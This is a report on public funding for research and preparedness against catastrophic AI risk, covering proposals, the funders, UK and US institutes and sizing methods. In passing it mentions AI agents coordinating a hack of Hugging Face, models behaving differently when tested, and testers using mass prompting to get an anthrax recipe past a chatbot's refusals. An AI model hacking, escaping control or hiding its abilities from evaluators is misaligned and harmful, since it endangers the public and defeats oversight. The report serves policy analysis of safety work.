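# Public funds for research and preparedness on existential risks from AI: proposals, precedents and how their size is set

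## What a public fund for AI risk would do, and who pays now

A public fund for AI risk would be money that one or more governments control and spend on making an AI catastrophe less likely and preparing in case one begins. Private donors and AI companies now pay for most of this work, and some governments, including Britain's, add smaller sums. Several economists and researchers think the work is badly underfunded. Others doubt that taxpayers should fill the gap, or that the work needs more money.

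The catastrophes at issue begin when somebody misuses an AI system or when people lose control of one. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, lists cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons among the dangers of misuse. It notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Loss of control means that an AI system follows a course its operators did not intend and cannot readily stop. Something like this has already happened on a small scale, when agents built on OpenAI's models coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, over several days (Coefficient Giving, *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026).

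A catastrophic risk is the chance of a very large-scale disaster, whether or not humanity recovers. An existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) concede that the conditions that could set off the worst cases remain poorly understood. Anyone who proposes a fund therefore has to decide how much to spend on protection against a disaster whose probability nobody knows.

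### Research and preparedness

A public fund would pay for research on how to make AI systems safe and how to tell whether they are. Much of this is alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. The rest includes tests for dangerous abilities and methods for monitoring AI systems as they work. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder in the field, recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It also gave a first $10 million to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

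Preparedness is the capacity, built before a disaster, to detect it, limit it and recover from it. For an engineered pandemic, this means early detection of outbreaks, protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medical countermeasures. Zaremba's list for the charity that controls OpenAI, in *Resilience in the age of AI* (2026), includes all four. For cyberattacks, it means finding and patching flaws, especially for important organisations that cannot afford to do it themselves. There is less agreement on what preparedness for loss of control involves. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh want developers to keep ways for humans to take over a system, cut back its functions, return it to an earlier version or shut it down. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they examined had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses, and emergency response and cross-border exercises were also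 weak.

Preparedness is easier to budget for than research, because stockpiles and drills have known costs, whereas doubling a research budget might not bring an answer sooner. Some preparedness is useful even if no AI catastrophe happens, since masks and outbreak detection also help in a natural epidemic. But masks expire and trained staff leave, so the spending has to continue for as long as the danger lasts. Stockpiles might also do very little against an AI system that had already escaped all human control, so protection would have to come almost entirely from preventing that loss of control.

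### A dedicated fund or a yearly appropriation

A government could pay for all this through an appropriation, which is a legislature's permission to spend a stated sum, usually for one year. Or it could set up a dedicated fund, which is money that a law or agreement reserves for one purpose, with its own rules for income and spending.

The main benefit of a dedicated fund is continuity. Research groups need time to hire and plan, so Coefficient Giving argues that money today is worth more to them than money in two years. For the same reason, its recent grants to Redwood Research and Epoch AI run for two and three years. A laboratory whose budget depends on a yearly vote cannot safely offer anyone a three-year post. Preparedness is also easy for a finance ministry to cut when it looks for savings, because in a calm year it produces nothing that voters can see.

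This protection makes the fund less flexible. Legislators cannot move the money to a more urgent need, and they lose the yearly review of what it achieved. This matters more than usual in AI because the field changes so fast. Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety went from $168 million in 2024 to an expected $1 billion or more in 2026, and a spending formula from 2024 would already look outdated. The protection is also incomplete, since a legislature that creates a fund can amend its rules.

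### The economic case for public money

Safety knowledge is what economists call a public good. One person's use of it leaves no less for others, and it is hard to keep people who did not pay from benefiting. If a laboratory publishes a reliable way to detect that a model is deceiving its testers, every developer can use the method and the public is safer. The laboratory gets only a small share of that benefit, so it does too little of this work. Governments have the same incentive to spend too little, because a discovery that one country pays for also protects the rest. A developer can keep a safety method secret, which greatly reduces the public benefit, but a public funder can make publication a condition of the grant.

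Developers also do not bear the full harm of a disaster, because the most that shareholders can lose is the value of their company. Anthropic could seek a valuation of more than $2 trillion, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* (2026). The US government values preventing one expected death at around $10 million. By that measure, a disaster that killed 200,000 people would do about $2 trillion of harm, enough to wipe out the company. A disaster that killed 20 million would do a hundred times as much harm, but shareholders would lose the same amount. A firm that counted only its own losses would treat the two alike and spend too little on any measure that mainly prevents the larger one.

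Competition makes this worse. Suppose two developers each choose between careful work and racing. If both are careful, each gets a payoff of 3; if both race, each gets 1; if only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each developer does better by racing whatever the other does (4 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so both race and each gets 1. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Anthropic's filings fit it fairly well. Its prospectus describes safety research as competing with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), interprets the prospectus as ruling out any slowdown unless the rest of the industry joins.

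How much a fund would help here is less clear than its advocates sometimes suggest. Public money can pay for safety work that racing firms neglect, but it does not change the payoffs, so a firm in a race will still decline to use a safety method that slows it down. The model also leaves out the fact that a catastrophe would hit the firm that raced as well as everybody else. If firms took that seriously, the payoff from racing alone might drop from 4 to, say, 2, and each firm would prefer to be careful as long as it could trust the other to be careful too. The firms would then need a way to check on each other, and a fund could pay for independent inspectors.

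### Objections

Developers already have reasons to pay for safety work, since customers want models that follow instructions and accidents bring lawsuits. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, 2026), a Reuters report, gives Anthropic's own estimate that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one July week went to safety. The share was 12% for research that AI systems carried out themselves. Anthropic called the figures conservative. They show that private motives produce some safety research, though one week at one company is thin evidence, and the prospectus gives no sum for safety spending. Commercial motives are also strongest for failures that customers notice and weakest for rare disasters whose damage would far exceed what the company could pay. Developers would gain little from preparedness measures such as stockpiling masks.

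Public money may also replace private money instead of adding to it, though the little evidence there is suggests otherwise. UK AISI, the government institute that runs Britain's Alignment Project, announced that the grant programme has reached £27 million with help from partners that include Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. But these sums are small, and a large programme might have a different effect. The objection is harder to answer when it comes to staff. Coefficient Giving names staff time as the main limit on its own growth, and *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for its AI teams, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to put tens of billions of dollars into the field within several years but depend on a tiny number of advisers to vet projects. Another billion from government might mostly bid up the salaries of the same few hundred people,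 at least at first. Spending on preparedness equipment does not run into that limit so quickly.

Another worry is that safety research speeds up AI development. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model toward the ones they prefer, grew largely out of alignment work and then helped to make chatbots good enough to sell. Safety and capability work overlap enough that Anthropic needed an accounting rule, under which computing power that advances both equally counts as capability work. The worry is serious for some alignment research but hardly applies to air filters or outbreak detection, so it matters more for deciding what a fund should pay for than for deciding whether to have one.

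Finally, regulation may achieve more than spending. A rule that binds every developer changes their incentives to race, which a grant cannot do, and it costs the treasury little. Anthropic gave US lawmakers a draft bill that would let the government block a model if it risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic to shift some shares into new 'public good' fund* (2026). To enforce such a law, a regulator would need research into tests that identify which models carry that risk. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Regulation also needs political support, and in September 2026 President Trump rejected new federal regulation and agreed with company leaders on outside auditors and stronger internal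 controls.

### Who pays now

Developers probably pay for a large part of safety research, but nobody outside the companies can say how much. Anthropic's spending can be roughly estimated. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) puts the company's computing bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.95 billion, of which at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use. If 6% of that $5.93 billion went to safety, Anthropic spent about $360 million on computing for safety in six months, before salaries. The 6% is one week's share and may not apply to the whole half-year or to all of these uses, so the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

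Philanthropic funding is better documented. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists eleven funders with their actual giving in 2025, expected giving in 2026 and staff for this work.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | 13 |
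| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | 2 |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | 8 |
| All eleven funders, added up | about $550 million | about $1.8 billion | |

Many entries in the table are best guesses. Some grants appear twice because one funder passed money to another. Coefficient Giving's own figure for 2025 is $351 million. Longview's 2026 figure is double an estimate for half the year. The table also leaves out most preparedness funding. Coefficient Giving counts its biosecurity grants separately, at more than $150 million so far in 2026.

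The OpenAI Foundation may come to outweigh all the others. The nonprofit controls OpenAI and held a stake in it worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). In October 2025 it pledged $25 billion to curing diseases and to what it calls AI resilience. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) notes that the pledge has no time frame. Spread evenly over ten years, it would come to $2.5 billion a year, but the split between disease and AI is still unknown.

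The OpenAI Foundation granted $7.6 million in 2024 and about $41 million in 2025. In March 2026 its chair, Taylor, in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (2026), promised a combined total of at least $1 billion over the following year for health, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes. Zaremba wrote that by June the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in AI resilience grants, a category that includes the effects of AI on young people. In early December the Chinese news site TMTPost, in *OpenAI Nonprofit Foundation's Assets Reach $167 Billion* (2026), reported that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars.

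The industry's joint effort is tiny by comparison. In late 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founders of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, joined several philanthropic partners to set up the AI Safety Fund with a little over $10 million. Anthropic alone now spends that much on computing in about five hours. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* (2025) lists 11 projects that share just over $5 million. The fund chose them from more than 100 proposals, and they include monitors for AI agents that secretly work against their users and a tool for detecting biological threats designed with AI.

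Philanthropy and Anthropic's safety computing together total roughly $2.5 billion for 2026. The true total, including other developers, is higher, but no published figure shows by how much. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing contracts alone will cost about $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver. All the philanthropic money in the table is less than 2% of that.

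### Whether developers' money can be independent

Much of the new money comes from the companies whose products the research is meant to evaluate. *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* (Transformer, 2025) reported that the boards of the OpenAI Foundation and the company were virtually identical when OpenAI restructured in 2025. A committee of the nonprofit can halt a model's release, which is a real safeguard, but the Foundation's wealth consists almost entirely of OpenAI's value. Research that gave regulators grounds to restrict OpenAI would therefore shrink the endowment that paid for it. The AI Safety Fund has also moved closer to its donors. The Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, used to manage the fund, but the Frontier Model Forum took over after Meridian began to close down in 2025.

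Anthropic will put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* (2026) describes as a wholly owned subsidiary. The stake would be worth about $63 billion at the $74 share price that Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) cites. Anthropic has named the effects of AI on workers as one focus of the fund but has not yet said who will govern it. Anthropic's founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their shares, but the pledges are not binding.

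One remedy is to let somebody else choose the projects, as OpenAI did when it funded alignment research through Britain's grant programme. OpenAI noted that the programme already had a large pool of expert-reviewed proposals. But a donor can still decline to give again, unlike a company that owes a compulsory levy. Researchers also need access to companies' evidence, which secure funding does not guarantee. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the outside evaluators found most informative, a fact they had negotiated the right to reveal. A public fund could pay the evaluators' salaries, but access to the files would require a law or a contract.

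### Ways of setting the size

There are at least seven ways to decide how large a fund should be. A government can estimate willingness to pay, the most that people would give up for a stated reduction in risk, as the economist Charles Jones has done for AI. It can put together a costed package of measures whose benefits exceed their costs. It can require a fixed share of AI budgets, and some researchers have proposed one third. It can set a performance target, such as finding most of the dangerous asteroids, and pay whatever it costs to reach it. A needs assessment adds up the costs of activities that the parties have already agreed are required. With a levy, the fund spends what comes in, which depends on the rate and the size of the industry. A loss reserve is large enough to cover the damage that its managers expect in a bad year.

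## Proposals for a large public research programme

Most proposals for a public research programme are more precise about what to fund than about how much to spend. They range from secure government laboratories to a tax credit that lets companies choose every project. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, spends about $10 million a year on its main office for testing AI models.

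### A Manhattan Project for AI safety

Samuel Hammond's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) is the most centralised proposal. The US government would build data centres cut off from outside networks, so that a dangerous model could not escape onto the internet. It would compel OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to disclose their plans in confidence and to work together on safety. Outside scientists would get access to large models, and the government would train models for its own use. Officials from the Energy Department or the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would oversee the project.

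Hammond sorts research into three tiers, like the safety levels of biology laboratories. Companies could freely continue ordinary uses of existing models. Companies that wanted to build models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, would have to disclose their plans and accept safety tests and outside audits. The largest training runs could take place only inside the government's secure facilities.

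These facilities would do work that companies have little commercial reason to do. Researchers there would train models too expensive to sell at a profit, and would deliberately train some models to misbehave, to see how failures arise before commercial models reach the same level. Hammond thought several billion dollars would be enough. He compared this with the cost of training GPT-4, at most $200 million, and with the original Manhattan Project, which cost $24 billion in today's money. In 2023, his figure could have paid for a training run at least ten times as expensive as GPT-4's. Anthropic alone now spends more than his figure on computing every six months, so a programme that tried to stay years ahead of industry would probably need tens of billions of dollars a year. A cheaper version could test the companies' own models in secure facilities, but it would not provide the early warning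 that Hammond wanted most.

The project might also create the kind of system it is meant to protect people from. Hammond accepts this risk because he would rather a sudden jump in AI abilities happened under controlled conditions, where the results might provide a solid reason to stop. His argument depends on the system staying isolated. The Hugging Face attack gives some reason to doubt that it would, although Hammond's most secure data centres would have no outside connection.

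He leaves the choice of research projects fairly open. Independent alignment organisations would help set the priorities and might run the project. The money could fund competitions, small teams that each tackle one technical problem, or projects like those of DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research.

### An international research body

A national programme will serve its own country's interests first. In *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, Frazier (2024) argues that research on AI risks needs steady money, scarce experts and independence from national and commercial aims, and that an international body has the best chance of getting all three. Frazier considers two models for such a body, and has separately proposed an AI version of Superfund, the American programme for cleaning up toxic waste.

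CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, does its own research in one place. Each member country's contribution depends on its average national income over three years and on the programmes it takes part in. Members have one vote each regardless of what they pay, and they have no guarantee that CERN will spend the money in their territory. The founding treaty rules out military work. Several members closed their national laboratories and moved the staff to CERN. Frazier doubts that governments would do the same for AI, which has obvious military and commercial value. Governments also agree much less about what AI research is for.

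The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) relies on volunteer scientists to review published research and does none of its own. 195 governments oversee the work by consensus. Frazier thinks this model would be easier to copy, but he warns against copying its funding. When the United States withdrew its $2 million in 2017, the panel lost nearly half of its annual operating budget. An AI panel would also have to pay its experts, who have lucrative alternatives, and report far more often than the IPCC, which reports every six or seven years. Frazier gives no budget for such a panel.

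The easier model, a panel that reviews published work, would lack most of what Frazier wanted from an international body. He argues that countries must pool computing power and data because none can afford enough alone, but such a panel needs little of either. The International AI Safety Report is already a review of this kind. If the field mainly lacks experiments, a better-funded review would not supply them.

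Frazier's history of American physics is also a useful warning for Hammond's plan, because a large laboratory that depends on yearly votes can lose its funding halfway through construction. In 1992 the House of Representatives voted to stop funding the Superconducting Super Collider, a $5 billion machine, while CERN was working on a similar one at about an eighth of the cost.

### Spending while regulation is blocked

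In *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, Fox (2025), who works at a think tank in Berlin, argues that governments will not regulate AI strictly until a shock alarms the public, but that they could greatly increase spending on alignment in the meantime. He defines alignment broadly enough to include defences against people who try to get around a model's safeguards. He thinks the spending should not divide the two parties, because both want to prevent engineered pandemics and attacks on power grids. He adds that current budgets are so low that even a modest increase should pay for promising work that nobody has funded yet.

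Fox expected a shock within one to three years, and the Hugging Face attack came to light about 16 months later. Members of Congress responded with several bills, but in September 2026 President Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* Fox's case for spending therefore still applies. But he also argues that companies use quiet periods to make themselves too important to regulate, and research grants do nothing to prevent that.

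Congress has spent little so far. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times as much. CAISI is part of NIST, and the 2026 spending agreement quoted by Federal Budget IQ sets aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI research, including up to $10 million for CAISI. MacKenzie's *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs* reports that another $30 million goes to the National AI Research Resource, which gives outside researchers shared computing power. A federal task force had wanted $2.6 billion for it. It is hard to give a total for AI safety because these programmes also cover ordinary AI research,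 and other agencies pay for some safety work out of their general budgets.

Two proposals from 2026 would increase CAISI's share. The draft Great American AI Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. It would also override state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). A narrower bill, H.R. 9363, would provide $20 million a year, and the House science committee approved it unanimously in June. Obernolte offered an amendment to raise this to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. The $100 million figure is therefore one legislator's estimate, not the total of a costed list of tasks.

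These bills would only authorise the money. Congress would have to appropriate it separately and could appropriate less. For 2027, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $1.1 billion in total for NIST, down from $1.85 billion in 2026. In early December the government was still running on a temporary spending measure due to expire on 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026).

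The administration supports federal testing but opposes strict regulation. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the House in July that CAISI would benefit from more resources, mainly to recruit experts to work temporarily in government. In June Trump signed an executive order on AI safety and cybersecurity that relies on voluntary checks. He has called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" and argues that strongly enforced regulation would bankrupt the industry. These positions are consistent if companies can pay for most of their own checks while a small federal centre supplies standards and expertise. But the administration has not favoured public research spending in general. FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies* reports that it asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation by 57% for 2026 and that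 Congress refused. In July it pledged $5 billion for the use of AI in science, but Kratsios said that federal research funding as a whole would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

The unanimous committee vote supports Fox's view that money for safety need not divide the parties. But politics has still affected the work itself. The White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, partly out of hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In June the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

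If CAISI got $100 million a year, its main difficulty would be hiring. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that testing a model takes much less computing power than training one, but the experts who can do it earn far more in industry. If each cost $500,000 a year with overheads, $100 million would employ 200 people, leaving nothing for the classified computers that some tests require. Many of the staff would come from the companies whose models they test and might hope to return, so Khan thinks rules on conflicts of interest would be essential.

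### A tax credit instead of grants

A tax credit would avoid the hiring problem, because the government would not need experts to choose projects. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* proposes a 25% credit for companies that spend more on AI safety and security research than they did the year before. Companies would have to publish the findings, with redactions for security, and maintain a public policy on how they manage risks. The Treasury and the tax authority would run the scheme, which would expire after ten years. The group's main example of the problem the credit is meant to address is OpenAI, which promised 20% of its computing power to a new alignment team in 2023 and disbanded the team less than a year later.

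The wording leaves open whether the 25% applies to all of a company's safety research or only to the increase. Suppose a company raises its spending from $100 million to $140 million a year and keeps it there for ten years. If the credit covers only the increase, the company gets $10 million in the first year and nothing afterwards, because $140 million becomes the new baseline. That is 2.5% of the extra $400 million it spends over the decade, which would change few decisions. If the credit covers all safety research, the company gets $35 million in the first year, but $25 million of that is for research it was already doing. Congress could instead fix the baseline at one year's spending, here $100 million, and the company would get $10 million every year.

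Taxpayers would bear the cost of the tax credit in lost revenue, and Congress would not control the total. Qualifying research includes alignment and protection against attacks, but also data privacy, bias and how people work with AI, so a company could claim the credit for work that has little to do with catastrophes. Universities and charities would gain nothing because they generally pay no income tax on their research. The credit would mostly increase developers' research on their own products, where independence is most in doubt.

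### Which research to buy

A government that prefers grants needs a way to choose between fields. For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 replied, each rating areas they knew. Of the 43 who described their jobs, about half were academics and only one worked mainly for a government.

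The respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The first was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in damage. The second was that about $10 million more over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues call these importance and tractability, and rank the areas by multiplying the two average scores. The table gives three of the highest-ranked areas, followed by three that the respondents considered important but hard to advance with $10 million.

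| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Product | People rating importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3 |
| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
| Controlling access to models | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | 4 |
| Securing the supply chain | 4.57 | 3.00 | 13.71 | 7 |
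| Preventing a model from copying itself out | 4.00 | 2.75 | 11.00 | 4 |

Thirteen of the fifteen top areas scored at least 4 on both questions. A funder that gave each of them $10 million would spend $130 million over two years, or $65 million a year. That is more than six times CAISI's present budget but small compared with philanthropic giving. The hard areas need larger and longer contracts. O'Brien and colleagues think government is the natural funder for these, because few others can commit large sums for many years.

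The exact ranking is not very reliable. If one of the three people who rated the importance of forecasting had given it a 3 instead of a 5, forecasting would have dropped from first to sixth. The respondents may also have favoured their own fields. Monitoring AI agents, which came fourth, is a safer choice because nine people rated it. The scores also don't measure what a second or third $10 million would achieve, so they can't be used to set the size of a large programme. And because the threshold for severe harm was only 100 deaths, an area could rank highly without doing much to prevent extinction. Theoretical work, which may take longer than two years to produce results, ranked near the bottom.

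### Choosing between the designs

The survey suggests that central laboratories and grants suit different work. Many groups can develop tests and monitoring tools at the same time for modest sums, and funding several makes sense when experts disagree about what will succeed. But each additional site that deliberately trains a dangerous model adds another place from which the model could escape or be stolen. A government could therefore start with grants and a larger testing centre, and build one secure facility for the experiments that need it. This would cost far less than Hammond's full plan. Khan notes that there are only about five leading developers, so government staff might run routine tests of new models faster and more independently than private assessors paid by the companies.

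It is harder to decide how much of the research to publish. The economic case for public money depends on everybody being able to use the results, and Frazier wants an international body partly because it could publish its methods more freely. But a full report on how a model helped testers to design a pathogen would be useful to anyone who wanted to make one. The secure facilities Hammond proposes would protect such findings, though they could also hide failures and weak research. Khan suggests that companies give a regulator a confidential, unredacted version of their safety reports so that it can check what the public version leaves out. The same arrangement would work for publicly funded research and for the tax credit, where companies would otherwise have a strong say in what to withhold.

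Hammond wants to avoid long consultations between agencies and with the public, because AI develops too quickly for them. Such consultations can be slow. The IPCC's scientists, for example, received more than 142,000 comments on the drafts of one assessment. Khan defends public consultation on binding rules, because without it the companies with the most expertise can quietly shape the rules in their own favour. Both can be right, since a research grant compels nobody and needs much less consultation than an order to hand over a model. Hammond's plan combines research with compulsory powers, so the powers would probably delay the research. A legislature could start the research before debating the powers.

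A programme that is set up quickly is also easier to undo. The executive branch created CAISI without a law, and FedScoop notes that the centre still lacks formal authorisation from Congress. This leaves the administration largely free to change the centre's leaders and its work. H.R. 9363 would make CAISI permanent in law. To protect the research, Congress would also have to give the director a fixed term and the right to publish.

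## Britain's AI Security Institute and its grants

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best-funded government body that regularly tests advanced AI models, according to *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026). It also gives grants to outside researchers. In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, as part of an AI package of about £600 million.

### From taskforce to institute

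The institute's funding began with £100 million that Rishi Sunak's government announced in April 2023 for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are large AI systems, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that can do many tasks. The government modelled the group on its COVID-19 vaccine taskforce and had it report directly to the Prime Minister. Safety was only one of its aims. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money would also go into infrastructure for the models and buying AI for public services, so that Britain would have its own capability and use it widely.

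The emphasis changed within months. In September 2023 the government told Parliament that it had renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce. In November Sunak launched its successor, the AI Safety Institute, at an international summit at Bletchley Park. He promised to invest in safe AI development for the rest of the decade, according to the government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The institute later changed its name to the AI Security Institute.

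The science and technology department, DSIT, allocated the institute £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 (DSIT, 2025). The Spending Review of June 2025, which set departments' budgets for several years ahead, gave it another £240 million (Civil Service World, *Spending Review*). DSIT then divided this into £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, to "maintain current operations" (DSIT, 2025). This cut the institute's annual funding by 9% in the first year and froze it afterwards. With inflation at 2%, the last £60 million would buy about 6% less than the first.

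The £120 million announced in October 2026 reverses the cut, but the government has not said how many years the money covers. If the institute spends it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget will rise to £100 million a year.

Budgets planned four years ahead give the institute more continuity than its American counterpart, CAISI, gets from yearly appropriations. But DSIT described its figures as a guide and kept the freedom to move money from weak programmes to stronger ones. In July 2026 the government moved the institute from DSIT to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly.

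### What the money buys

Most of the institute's work is testing. By July 2026 it had tested more than 30 advanced models and had over 100 technical staff, according to DSIT (2026). One team tries to get past the safeguards that developers build into their chatbots. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes four members of the team asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used software to send it thousands of prompts until it gave them a recipe. The team also got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. The team reports such weaknesses to the companies, which try to fix them and send back the results.

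Other staff measure what models can do. In spring 2026 they found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network much faster than a skilled human, who would need about 20 hours. They also study whether models notice they are being tested and behave differently. The institute gives away Inspect, its software for running tests, so other governments and researchers also benefit from it. It shares much of its other research only with certain agencies and companies.

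More money would not remove the main limits on this work, one of which is the institute's cap on pay. Apart from senior leaders, staff can earn at most £145,000 a year, and many of them have turned down offers worth millions from AI companies. Paying 150 staff the maximum would take about £22 million a year, a third of the institute's 2025/26 budget. It could probably afford to pay more, so the cap may limit hiring more than the budget does.

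The institute also has limited access to models. It has no regulatory power, and companies do not tell it how they train their best models. It can test a model before release only if the developer agrees, and the developer's own government may object. In September 2026 President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their latest models from British testers until American testers had finished, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government had since worked with the White House to keep its access.

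### The Alignment Project

The institute's early grant programmes were small. In May 2024 it offered £8.5 million for research on protecting society from dangers such as deepfakes and cyberattacks (UK government, *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*). A later Challenge Fund offered £5 million in grants of up to £200,000 (Government Technology, *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*).

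The Alignment Project is larger and funds only alignment research. It opened in July 2025 with just over £15 million (AI Security Institute, *Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). The total grew to over £27 million as more backers joined. Backers now include public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences, and the companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.

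Pooling the money lets researchers apply once instead of approaching each backer. Outside advisers, including Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Shafi Goldwasser, help choose the research priorities. The first round paid for more than 60 projects, with grants of between £50,000 and £1 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. The average grant was about £450,000. The project can also give researchers cloud computing and credits for companies' models, which allow experiments that few universities could afford. A member of the institute's alignment team can advise them throughout. Private investors may separately put money into work that could become a business.

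The grants suit theory and small experiments better than expensive engineering. The experts surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues thought that some important problems, such as securing the AI supply chain, would be hard to advance even with $10 million. A £1 million grant is less than a seventh of that. The AI Security Institute allows larger grants in some cases, but it made none in the first round.

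The institute says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. It gives no reason. Money may be one, because £27 million is nearly half of the institute's planned budget for 2026/27, even if partners would have paid part of it. Staff time may be another, since the alignment team has more than 60 projects to support and its own research to do. The institute said this before the government promised the extra £120 million, which could pay for another round.

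### How much more the field could use

Absorptive capacity is the amount of money a field can spend well in a given period. The Alignment Project provides some of the best evidence of AI safety's absorptive capacity, because its budget grew by about 80% after it opened and it still found enough projects to fund. The field could therefore absorb at least £27 million in one round by the standards of the people who chose the projects, though it will take some years to tell whether they chose well.

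The number of applicants a fund turns away is weak evidence of how many good projects lack money. The industry's AI Safety Fund turned down roughly nine in ten proposals. Dozens of good ones may have gone unfunded, but many of the rejected proposals may have been weak, and some applicants may have found money elsewhere. The count also leaves out people who never applied because the grants were too small for their plans. Reviewers' scores for the proposals just below the cut-off would be more useful. If those proposals were nearly as good as the ones above it, a fund could grow without lowering its standards much.

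If a bigger programme brings in new researchers, it need not just bid up the salaries of existing ones. The Alignment Project tries to recruit from other fields, including cognitive science and information theory. If it succeeds, each round will enlarge the field and make the next round's money easier to spend. But newcomers need guidance from people who know the subject, and those people are scarce.

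Canada has made one large grant rather than choosing between dozens of projects. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that the country is investing $150 million (roughly £80 million) in Bengio's efforts to build a safer kind of AI. This is about three times the size of the Alignment Project's first round. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, mentioned the grant when reporters asked him whether the country was leading on AI safety, but he did not say how many years it would last or what Bengio would have to deliver.

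A grant of this size can pay for things that £450,000 cannot, such as a permanent engineering team and enough computing power to train a large model. It also takes far fewer officials to manage. But the result depends heavily on one group's approach, and the government has no similar projects to compare it with. The grant also doesn't show that the field as a whole could use another $150 million, since few other researchers have Bengio's reputation or his ability to attract staff. Canada has not relied on this method alone, as its AI safety institute also backs the Alignment Project.

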